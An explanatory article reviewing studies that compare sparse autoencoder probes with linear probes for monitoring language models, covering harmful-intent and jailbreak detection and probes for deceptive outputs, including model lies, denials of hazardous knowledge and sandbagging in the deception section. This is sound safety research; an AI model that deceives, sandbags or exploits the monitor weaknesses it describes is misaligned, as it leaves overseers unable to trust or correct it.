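# Why sparse autoencoder features may fail to beat simple baselines on downstream safety tasks

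## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and why sparse features were expected to generalise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of a few units from a very large set. People can often name what a unit responds to, such as Arabic script, legal terms or mentions of living rooms. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their mathematics to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. The method reached commercial scale when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted interpretable units from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production-scale model from the AI company Anthropic.

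Safety researchers thought an SAE unit that responds to deception, or to requests for help with a weapon, could be used to detect them, and that turning the unit down might change how the model behaves. Simpler tools can do the same jobs, though, and have done better in most published comparisons. This surprised some of the people who ran the comparisons, and understanding why requires knowing what an SAE computes and what they expected it to add.

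### Activations and superposition

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called the activation, which is a few hundred numbers long in small models and several thousand in large ones. Researchers usually read the activation from the residual stream, which holds the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its own output to.

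SAEs build on the picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), where each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If several concepts are present in a text at strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is roughly $a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + \dots$, where $g_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model stores more than $n$ concepts by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. These directions interfere, so one active concept makes others look faintly active. Interference stays low as long as each concept is rare, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

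Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to compress synthetic concepts into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important concepts if all five were active most of the time. As the researchers made the concepts rarer, the networks began to store extra ones at an angle to each other, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence consistent with the effect in a small language model, where a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this make it hard to interpret the model one neuron at a time.

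### What the autoencoder computes

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to recover the set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treated this as a known problem called sparse dictionary learning. On its face the problem looks hopeless, because it means working out tens of thousands of strengths from a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and infinitely many answers fit. Only the assumption that nearly all the strengths are zero makes it tractable. The SAE is a cheap approximate solver:

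$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ is a much longer vector, with one entry for each unit, or latent. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, and the function $f$ (in the simplest version, ReLU) replaces every negative result with zero. A latent is active on a token if its entry in $z$ is above zero. The average number of latents active on a token goes by the name L0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its latent's value. Those columns are the dictionary, the directions that should, if all goes well, match the $g_i$ above. Training minimises

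$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, which are never negative, and penalising it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Training needs no labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of just 512 neurons to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

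Halving every latent value and doubling every dictionary direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out a problem that is harder to fix: the penalty also shrinks latents that should be strongly active, which harms the reconstruction. Their JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest latent values on each token, while BatchTopK SAEs fix that count only on average over a batch. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the first latents stay general.

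None of these objectives refers to meaning. A person or another language model assigns it afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent is active and writing a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by having a language model predict, from the description alone, how active the latent would be on other texts, and correlating the prediction with its actual activity. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the one for the letter W scored 0.55 and the one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that matched Arabic script well. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Papers tend to use "feature" both for the unit of the SAE and for the property of the text. It is safer to call the unit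 a latent and the property a concept, because how well they match is in dispute.

### Two kinds of probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. The standard one is the linear probe, usually a logistic regression. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$ and turns it into a probability, with the weights $w$ and bias $b$ fitted to labelled examples. People also call it a dense probe because it uses every coordinate of $x$.

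Gurnee and colleagues studied $k$-sparse probes, which may use at most $k$ inputs. Their inputs were neurons, but the same recipe works on latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the language model on each training text, passed the activation of the last token through the SAE's encoder, and ranked the latents by

$$\left|\, \text{mean of } z_i \text{ over positive examples} \;-\; \text{mean of } z_i \text{ over negative examples} \,\right| .$$

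They kept the top $k$ features and fitted a logistic regression to only those, using $k = 16$ for probes that a person could read through and $k = 128$ for performance. Taking the last token is one of several options. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team mostly pooled across the prompt by taking the maximum over all its tokens.

Most papers in this literature compare probes by AUROC (some write AUC), the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

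A made-up example with two-dimensional activations illustrates both probes. Suppose an SAE has three latents with dictionary directions $(1, 0)$ for danger, $(0, 1)$ for a closing bracket and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ for cookery, and its encoder uses the same directions with no bias. For the activation $x = (2, 1)$, the encoder computes 2, 1 and −2, which the ReLU turns into $z = (2, 1, 0)$. The decoder returns $(2, 1)$ exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, $3\lambda$. Suppose also that harmful prompts in the training data often ended in a closing bracket. A linear probe might then learn the score $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, while a 1-sparse probe on the danger latent might use $1.5\,z_1 - 1.5$. The two probes score four new prompts as follows, with positive scores meaning "harmful".

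| Prompt | Activation | Latents | Linear probe | 1-sparse SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ends in a bracket | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, no bracket | (1.2, 0) | (1.2, 0, 0) | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmless, ends in a bracket | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless, no bracket | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both probes give the first prompt a probability of about 0.82, but the linear probe gets the middle two prompts wrong. It ranks three of the four pairs of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, while the SAE probe ranks all four correctly. The SAE probe's result depends on having picked the right latent. If brackets had tracked harm closely enough in training, the ranking rule could have ranked the bracket latent first. A probe on that latent would have an AUROC of 0.375 here (counting a tie as half), below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

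### Safety tasks and their baselines

Smith and colleagues wanted downstream tasks that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. The most straightforward safety task of this kind is detection, which means deciding from a model's activations whether a user wants something harmful or whether the model is deceiving someone. The baseline is a linear probe trained on the raw activations, using the same labelled examples as the sparse autoencoder method.

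Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, for instance by adding the dictionary direction of one SAE latent. The baselines are giving the model a plain instruction in the prompt and adding the difference between its mean activations on two contrasting sets of texts. To remove knowledge, say about bioweapons, a researcher can hold the relevant latents at a fixed value. The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model until it no longer answers questions on the subject.

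All these baselines are simple in that they do not use an SAE. A linear probe needs a labelled dataset and a logistic regression, whereas using an SAE requires first training it on a vast number of activations.

### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can use to fit its training data: noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is peculiar to the training examples, as when the harmful prompts in a small dataset happen to be the ones that mention Tuesday. More data removes it, and an ordinary test set reveals it. A spurious correlation is harder to detect because it holds throughout the distribution that the training data came from and fails only outside it. True signal holds both within that distribution and outside it.

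Their own data contained a clear case of the second. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and a latent that responded to question marks separated the two very well because some Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the HarmBench prompts were instructions. A probe that relied on question marks would therefore have scored well on a test set drawn from the same two collections. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a similar problem in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, where they trained classifiers to detect prompts about bioweapons. One latent responded to requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active on 10 to 15% of the examples in several synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones, so the classifier gave it a large weight towards "harmless". This weight fitted the data, but a request for a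 dangerous protocol can also ask for italic headers.

Only out-of-distribution (OOD) data can separate the last two kinds of pattern. For harmful requests, this might mean prompts from other datasets, or prompts with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data.

### The expectation

The idea that sparsity should help predates SAE probes. Gurnee and colleagues argued in 2023 that a probe limited to a few neurons lacks the capacity to memorise patterns that merely correlate with a concept, so its success is better evidence that the model represents the concept itself. SAEs seemed to strengthen this argument because their latents are generally easier to interpret than neurons.

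Smith and colleagues write that, before their experiments, they expected sparse probes to hold up better than dense ones on unfamiliar inputs. A dense probe has a free weight for every coordinate, so it can combine many faint traces of formatting, topic or length if they lower the training loss. The researchers assumed that "harmful intent" was a fairly simple logical expression built from a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good SAE would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each. A probe limited to, say, five latents would then find the relevant ones and have no room for the faint traces.

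An SAE computes $z$ entirely from the activation $x$, so an SAE probe has no information about a text that a linear probe on $x$ lacks. Any advantage has to come from inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, which matters most when the data leave the answer open. Kantamneni and colleagues saw little reason for SAE probes to do better when there are plenty of balanced, correctly labelled examples. They looked instead for an advantage in cases where examples are few, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

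Each assumption can fail separately. Harmful intent may not reduce to a short expression, since it depends partly on what the people who labelled the data had in mind. The SAE may lack a latent for one of the concepts in that expression, or have only an imprecise one. I think the hardest objection to answer is that a spurious pattern can have a latent as clean as any other.

Sparsity limits how many features a probe can use, but not which ones, and the question-mark latent was about as clearly defined as latents get. In retrospect, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

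### Why usefulness serves as the test

Researchers use prompt classification as an indirect test of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to help them understand models, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In a toy setting, Bussmann and colleagues generated synthetic data from a known tree of concepts and checked the latents against the true directions. This check isn't available for a real model, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists.

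Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they combined reading latents by hand, counting how often they were active, measuring reconstruction error and experimenting on toy models. Much of the later work scored SAEs on reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues object that lower reconstruction error need not mean a better understanding of the model. They argue that if SAEs do improve understanding, using them should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

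Results from a single task are weak evidence for or against SAEs. SAEs may fail because the task suits them badly, or succeed because the researchers happened to choose a favourable task or for a reason other than the one the researchers had in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues note that earlier positive results each examined one example in detail, against baselines of uneven quality. Their own comparison covers 113 datasets.

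## What direct comparisons between SAE probes and linear probes found

Kantamneni and colleagues presented their comparison at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It used 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. A few datasets, such as those of toxic chat messages and hate speech, are close to safety work, but most are unrelated to it. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary for other researchers, that they wanted a wide range of hard tasks so that they would not look only where results were easy to find.

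### Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit

The main experiments used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Kantamneni and colleagues used five baseline methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from. The SAE probes were all logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, drawn from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

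A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who has to pick a method before seeing the test data. Write $V(p)$ for the AUROC of a probe $p$ on validation examples, which the practitioner holds back from training, and $T(p)$ for its AUROC on the test set. With a set $B$ of baselines and a set $S$ of SAE probes, the practitioner picks

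$$p_B = \arg\max_{p \in B} V(p) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_{B \cup S} = \arg\max_{p \in B \cup S} V(p),$$

depending on whether SAE probes are available. The value of having them is $T(p_{B \cup S}) - T(p_B)$. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.85 on validation, the practitioner would have kept the baseline and the difference would be zero. The researchers call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow.

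The first comparison used standard conditions, with balanced classes, correct labels and 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset had. The practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The whole fall came from those 14 tasks, since the score doesn't change when the practitioner picks a baseline. The test is therefore lenient, because a terrible SAE probe doesn't lower the average if its validation score is also terrible. A direct comparison of averages, without the selection step, also favoured logistic regression.

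Neither result surprised the researchers much, since they had hoped SAE probes would help in harder conditions. Logistic regression already scored above 0.98 on several of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

For scarce data, the researchers varied the number of training examples in 20 steps from 2 to 1,024. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples in both the training and test sets in 19 steps from 5% to 95%. Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any step, even though the practitioner picked one on up to 40 datasets in each condition. Some of those picks mean little, because most methods reach a perfect validation score with a handful of training examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The practitioner also picked SAE probes more often when one class was very rare, but this did not improve test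 scores.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested label noise with a different design, because wrong labels also corrupt the validation scores that practitioners rely on. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, then compared a single SAE probe (128 latents from the smallest SAE) with logistic regression on a clean test set. The SAE probe did better in many individual cases but not on average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased.

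Smith and colleagues say this work found an advantage for SAE probes when labels were highly corrupted, and potentially when data were scarce, but its averages do not show one. They may be describing an earlier round of results, which Kantamneni and Engels had posted a few months before. Kantamneni and Engels describe the later results as "substantially more negative".

The pattern held on a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that use the TopK design instead of JumpReLU. A few datasets favoured SAE probes more clearly than any had on Gemma, but the averages did not. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the researchers tried eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs produced slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probes also performed better with less sparse SAEs and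 with larger values of $k$, and neither result fits the idea that sparsity is what helps.

Some features of the benchmark favour one side. The researchers used test scores to choose the SAEs and values of $k$, a small leak that can only make the SAE probes look better. Including several SAE probes works against them, because each is another chance for a poor probe to score well on validation by luck. The choice of layer probably matters more. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a reader of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objected that a concept might occupy a few latents at one layer and not at another. At the wrong layer, a dense probe can still combine many weak traces of the concept, but a probe on 16 latents cannot. Someone replied that a fixed layer does favour linear probes somewhat, but that they expected the difference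 to be small. Rerunning the benchmark with a choice of layers for every method would settle the question.

The discussion also raised a broader objection: even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, might do worse than a linear probe on this test. If so, the benchmark reveals little about how useful SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the model's true features, if known, might offer only a mild advantage over linear probing, and they suggest repeating the exercise on toy models whose features are known. Even so, the objection gives no reason to choose an SAE for building a classifier now, because a linear probe takes less compute and is on average at least as good.

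### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

A March 2025 study by Smith and colleagues focused on unfamiliar inputs. Its probes used the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT (the chat version of the model) to predict whether a user wanted something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied, so the task differed from predicting refusals.

The training data came from HarmBench and Alpaca. The researchers wrapped some of the harmful prompts in known jailbreaks, many of which ask the model to play a role. They also built harmless prompts that look harmful by placing dangerous-sounding text inside an innocuous request, such as a request to count its words. The OOD set came from other datasets, including a collection of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used jailbreaks and innocuous requests absent from training. When similar jailbreaks differed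 in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training set to make generalisation harder. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

Smith and colleagues read the activations at layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. Pooling over the whole prompt was generally best, but using only the token that closes the user's turn did almost as well. They guess that the model already gathers information about harm at that token.

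The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single SAE latents did much worse and failed to fit even the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data improved the results, and the best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases but did not match it.

Probes on 2 to 50 latents did better. Smith and colleagues found that a sparse probe with 5 or more latents closes most of the gap to the linear probe, though fitting the training set takes about 20. But even sparse probes that were nearly perfect on familiar prompts performed worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped. The researchers had predicted the opposite. How they chose the latents doesn't explain the result, at least among the methods they tried, since ranking latents by mean difference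 and fitting a regression that sets most weights to zero gave similar results.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best match it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that a dense probe would learn spurious patterns and fail on new jailbreaks, but weaker evidence about tasks on which linear probes do fail. The researchers had also already used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the two training collections that would otherwise have misled the linear probe. They thought their setup might be noisy, since many variations in how they fine-tuned the SAEs made no measurable difference.

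The team called the probing results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had found similar problems with probing, unlearning and steering, and the combined evidence persuaded the team to set aside fundamental SAE research for the time being. The success of the linear probes struck them almost as much, and they now expect these probes to be useful for monitoring unsafe behaviour in the most capable models, since this takes little compute.

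### Deception

Linear probes do not always generalise this well. Deception is harder to detect than harmful intent, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which the text may not reveal. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect strategic deception and also tried SAE probes. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better.

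In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on Apollo's role-playing dataset and tested it on three other Apollo datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on one version of an insider-trading scenario, 0.71 on another, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test scenarios scored between 0.87 and 0.95, using just 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. The activations therefore held enough information to do better, but the role-playing examples had led the original probe to a direction that did not work as well on the other scenarios.

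SAE probes were supposed to prevent this kind of failure. Yoo and Skapars tested a closely related idea using principal components instead of latents, that a probe generalises better if it can use only a small set of suitable directions. They searched for these directions using labels from the test scenarios, and found sets of 8 to 15 components with which a probe trained on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the test scenario. So suitable directions existed, but they were hard to find without those labels.

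Ranking the components by their weight in the original probe did not improve on using the full activation. Yoo and Skapars got better results by having a language model describe each component from example texts and rate how well it was likely to generalise, then keeping the 19 with the top rating. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading scenario and from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. The 19 components with the largest variance did much worse on both.

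The evidence is limited because the experiment used only one model and one training dataset, and the gain on sandbagging is small. Still, it suggests that limiting a probe to a few directions helps only if something besides the training labels guides the choice of directions. In the harmful-intent study and the 113-dataset benchmark, the features for the sparse SAE probes were chosen using only the training labels.

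In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (July 2026) compared probes trained on activations with probes trained on SAE latents. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by openly available models. The activations came from Gemma 2 27B, and the SAE had 131,072 latents. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression, along with an upper bound. For the upper bound, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and fitted a new probe to half of the resulting activations from the same test dataset.

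| What the model does | Activations | SAE latents | Upper bound, activations | Upper bound, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates what it is, for instance by claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

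Moustafa and colleagues conclude that latents and activations perform about equally well. On three of the four kinds of lie, however, both probes performed at or below chance. An AUROC of 0.35 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This is probably not a bug, because most probes on raw activations from another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, scored even lower on denials of hazardous knowledge, at around 0.12 to 0.19, and Liars' Bench had also reported scores far below 0.5 for this kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that a plain fabrication and a denial under safety pressure point in opposite directions inside the model. If so, a probe trained on one would misclassify the other, whether it uses latents or activations.

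The paper names one exception in favour of SAE latents, the two harm-pressure datasets in the last two rows of the table, but the AUROCs barely support it. On wrong answers in a harmful context, using latents raised AUROC by 0.01 for two of the seven probe types and lowered it by 0.01 for two others. On denials of hazardous knowledge, latents did worse for all seven. Recall, the share of lies that a probe catches at a fixed cut-off, rose in a few cases, once from 0.20 to 0.36, but fell in more. The largest AUROC gain for latents in the comparison was on a different dataset, in which the model misstates what it is. There, a simple probe built from the difference between class averages went from 0.53 to 0.63. Without significance tests, it is hard to conclude anything from differences of this size.

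The study also provides little evidence about sparse probes, because Moustafa and colleagues seem to have given their SAE probes all the latents. They therefore tested whether the SAE's representation makes lies easier to separate, not whether a few latents are enough.

### Jailbreak detection and newer SAEs

The largest reported gaps come from SAEGuardBench, which tests eight jailbreak detection methods on six datasets. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the following AUROCs.

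| Model | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Raw activations beat SAE features on all four models, and Rahman reports that the gap persisted across layers, with wider SAEs and with nonlinear classifiers. The direction of the result agrees with the harmful-intent study, but the size of the gaps should be treated with caution. Rahman attributes them to the reconstruction objective, which leads SAEs to discard low-variance directions that help separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. That could account for a loss on every model, but Rahman does not explain in the published summary why the SAE score for Llama 3.1 8B is slightly worse than guessing when a linear probe separates the same prompts fairly well. An unsuitable SAE or a badly fitted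 classifier could produce that score just as easily as missing information could. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on the same model and found no similar collapse, although their tasks and SAEs may have differed.

Another of Rahman's results suggests that fitting may account for some of the gap between the two columns. A classifier given both the SAE latents and the raw activations recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. It had all of the raw probe's input, so any shortfall must have come from the way it was fitted. Until someone reproduces the benchmark, the fact that raw activations win on every model is better evidence than the size of any individual margin.

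Rahman recommends using a linear probe on raw activations to flag harmful prompts, then using the SAE to give reviewers an explanation. In the preprint's tests, the ten most active latents included a safety-related concept for 98% of harmful prompts. Such latents can still be poor classifiers if they are also active on many harmless prompts.

The SAEs used in the harmful-intent study and the 113-dataset benchmark date from 2024 or build on SAEs from that year. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a newer collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used Matryoshka training and, for the chat models, fine-tuned the SAEs on the models' own responses to real user prompts. Both changes could plausibly help with a task like detecting harmful intent.

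Direct comparisons between Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and linear probes are hard to find. Rahman's figures for Gemma 3 4B may provide one, since Gemma Scope 2 covers that model, but the summary of the benchmark does not identify the SAEs. If they are from Gemma Scope 2, the newer SAEs did not help much, since the gap was 0.213 on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.237 on Gemma 2 2B.

### Four candidate explanations

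Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for why their sparse probes lost ground on unfamiliar prompts, and they suspect that several apply at once.

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, which would suggest a fundamental problem with SAEs.
- The latents may capture the concepts uncleanly, which better training might cure.
- Relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary, which better training might also cure.
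- Spurious patterns may have latents too, in which case removing those latents could help, although cleaning the training data had already done much the same.

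## Why good reconstruction does not make features useful

The easiest way for an SAE to lower its training loss is to reproduce whatever makes activations vary most. A property that matters for safety may account for very little of that variation, so the SAE may lack a direction for it or represent it uncleanly.

### When a latent stays off

Take a single concept with a direction $g$ of length 1, present in the activation at strength $a$, and a single latent whose dictionary direction is also $g$. If the latent has the value $z$, the reconstruction error is $\lVert a g - z g \rVert^2 = (a - z)^2$, so the training loss becomes

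$$L(z) = (a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0 .$$

The derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this value is negative, and the best permitted value is zero. The solution is therefore

$$z = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2) .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 2 gives a latent value of 1.5, and a concept of strength 0.4 gives zero. JumpReLU SAEs correct the shrinkage from 2 to 1.5. The zero is worse for a classifier, because the latents contain no information about a concept whose strength never exceeds $\lambda/2$.

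Other SAE designs also have this cut-off, but in a different place. A JumpReLU SAE has a flat penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Leaving the latent off adds $a^2$ to the loss and switching it on at $z = a$ adds $\lambda$, so it stays off whenever $a$ is below $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but it can activate only $K$ latents on each token, so if the directions are perpendicular, it represents only the $K$ strongest concepts.

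Rare concepts are at a disadvantage too. Putting the best $z$ back into the first loss shows that switching the latent on saves $(a - \lambda/2)^2$ compared with leaving it off. If the concept is present on a share $p$ of tokens, always at strength $a$, a latent reserved for it lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2 .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, giving a latent to a concept of strength 2 on 1% of tokens reduces the training loss 900 times as much as giving one to a concept of strength 1 on 0.01% of tokens. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so the second concept may not get one, however much it matters to a safety team. These formulas indicate what training favours but don't describe any particular SAE, because real concepts overlap and a real encoder only approximates the best $z$.

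### A label in 1% of the variance

Suppose that activations have two coordinates. The first records the topic of a prompt and has a variance of 99. The second is 2 if the user wants something harmful and 0 otherwise. Half of the prompts are harmful, so its variance is 1, and harm has nothing to do with topic. Now take an SAE that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and always outputs the average, 1, for the second. Its squared error is 1 on every prompt, which gives

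$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{1}{99 + 1} = 0.99 .$$

A linear probe on the raw activations can use the second coordinate to reach an AUROC of 1. The reconstructions preserve only the topic, so a probe on them does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. More training data or a more powerful classifier would not help, because a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic have identical reconstructions. An SAE that preserved only the second coordinate would explain just 1% of the variance, but a probe on its reconstructions would reach an AUROC of 1.

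Rahman attributes the gaps on SAEGuardBench to SAEs discarding low-variance directions. In real models, this is unlikely to remove a concept such as harmful intent entirely, because the concept is probably spread across many directions, some of which the SAE keeps. How much is lost therefore has to be measured.

### Probes on reconstructions

Smith and colleagues made that measurement in their harmful-intent study by training a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. Both have the same number of coordinates and the probe uses all of them, so any loss comes from the reconstruction rather than from the choice of latents. The table shows how much AUROC the probe lost compared with a probe trained on $x$.

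| SAE | Training data | In-distribution test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On out-of-distribution prompts, the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions misranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on raw activations misranks at most about one in a thousand. Testing only on familiar prompts would miss this gap, because there the reconstructions appear to preserve almost everything relevant.

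The team concluded that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. Redundant cues may explain why the results differ between the two test sets. The harmful and harmless prompts in the training collections differ in many ways, so a probe that loses some cues can still use others, until it is tested on prompts where those no longer work. However, some of the information may survive in $\hat{x}$ in a form that a linear probe cannot use, because $\hat{x}$ is a nonlinear function of $x$. The SAEs may also reconstruct unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately than ordinary text, or handle familiar concepts poorly in new combinations.

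Fine-tuning on chat data recovered about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss, but the team estimated that it closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. This suggests that fine-tuning helped partly by producing cleaner latents for harmful intent, not only by keeping more information in the reconstruction.

### What the error contains

The reconstruction error of Gemma Scope SAEs has a good deal of structure, so ignoring it may lose more than ignoring random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from $x$. They could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size. Shrinkage did not explain the result. They inferred that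 the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, each spanned by many directions.

Gao and colleagues had already noticed that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as SAEs grew. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggled on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with sparsity held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs widened, but the rest stayed about the same. A linear probe on raw activations, unlike a probe on latents, can use the subspaces that the SAE misses. These measurements do not show whether a label such as harmful intent lies in those subspaces, so the probes on reconstructions are more direct evidence.

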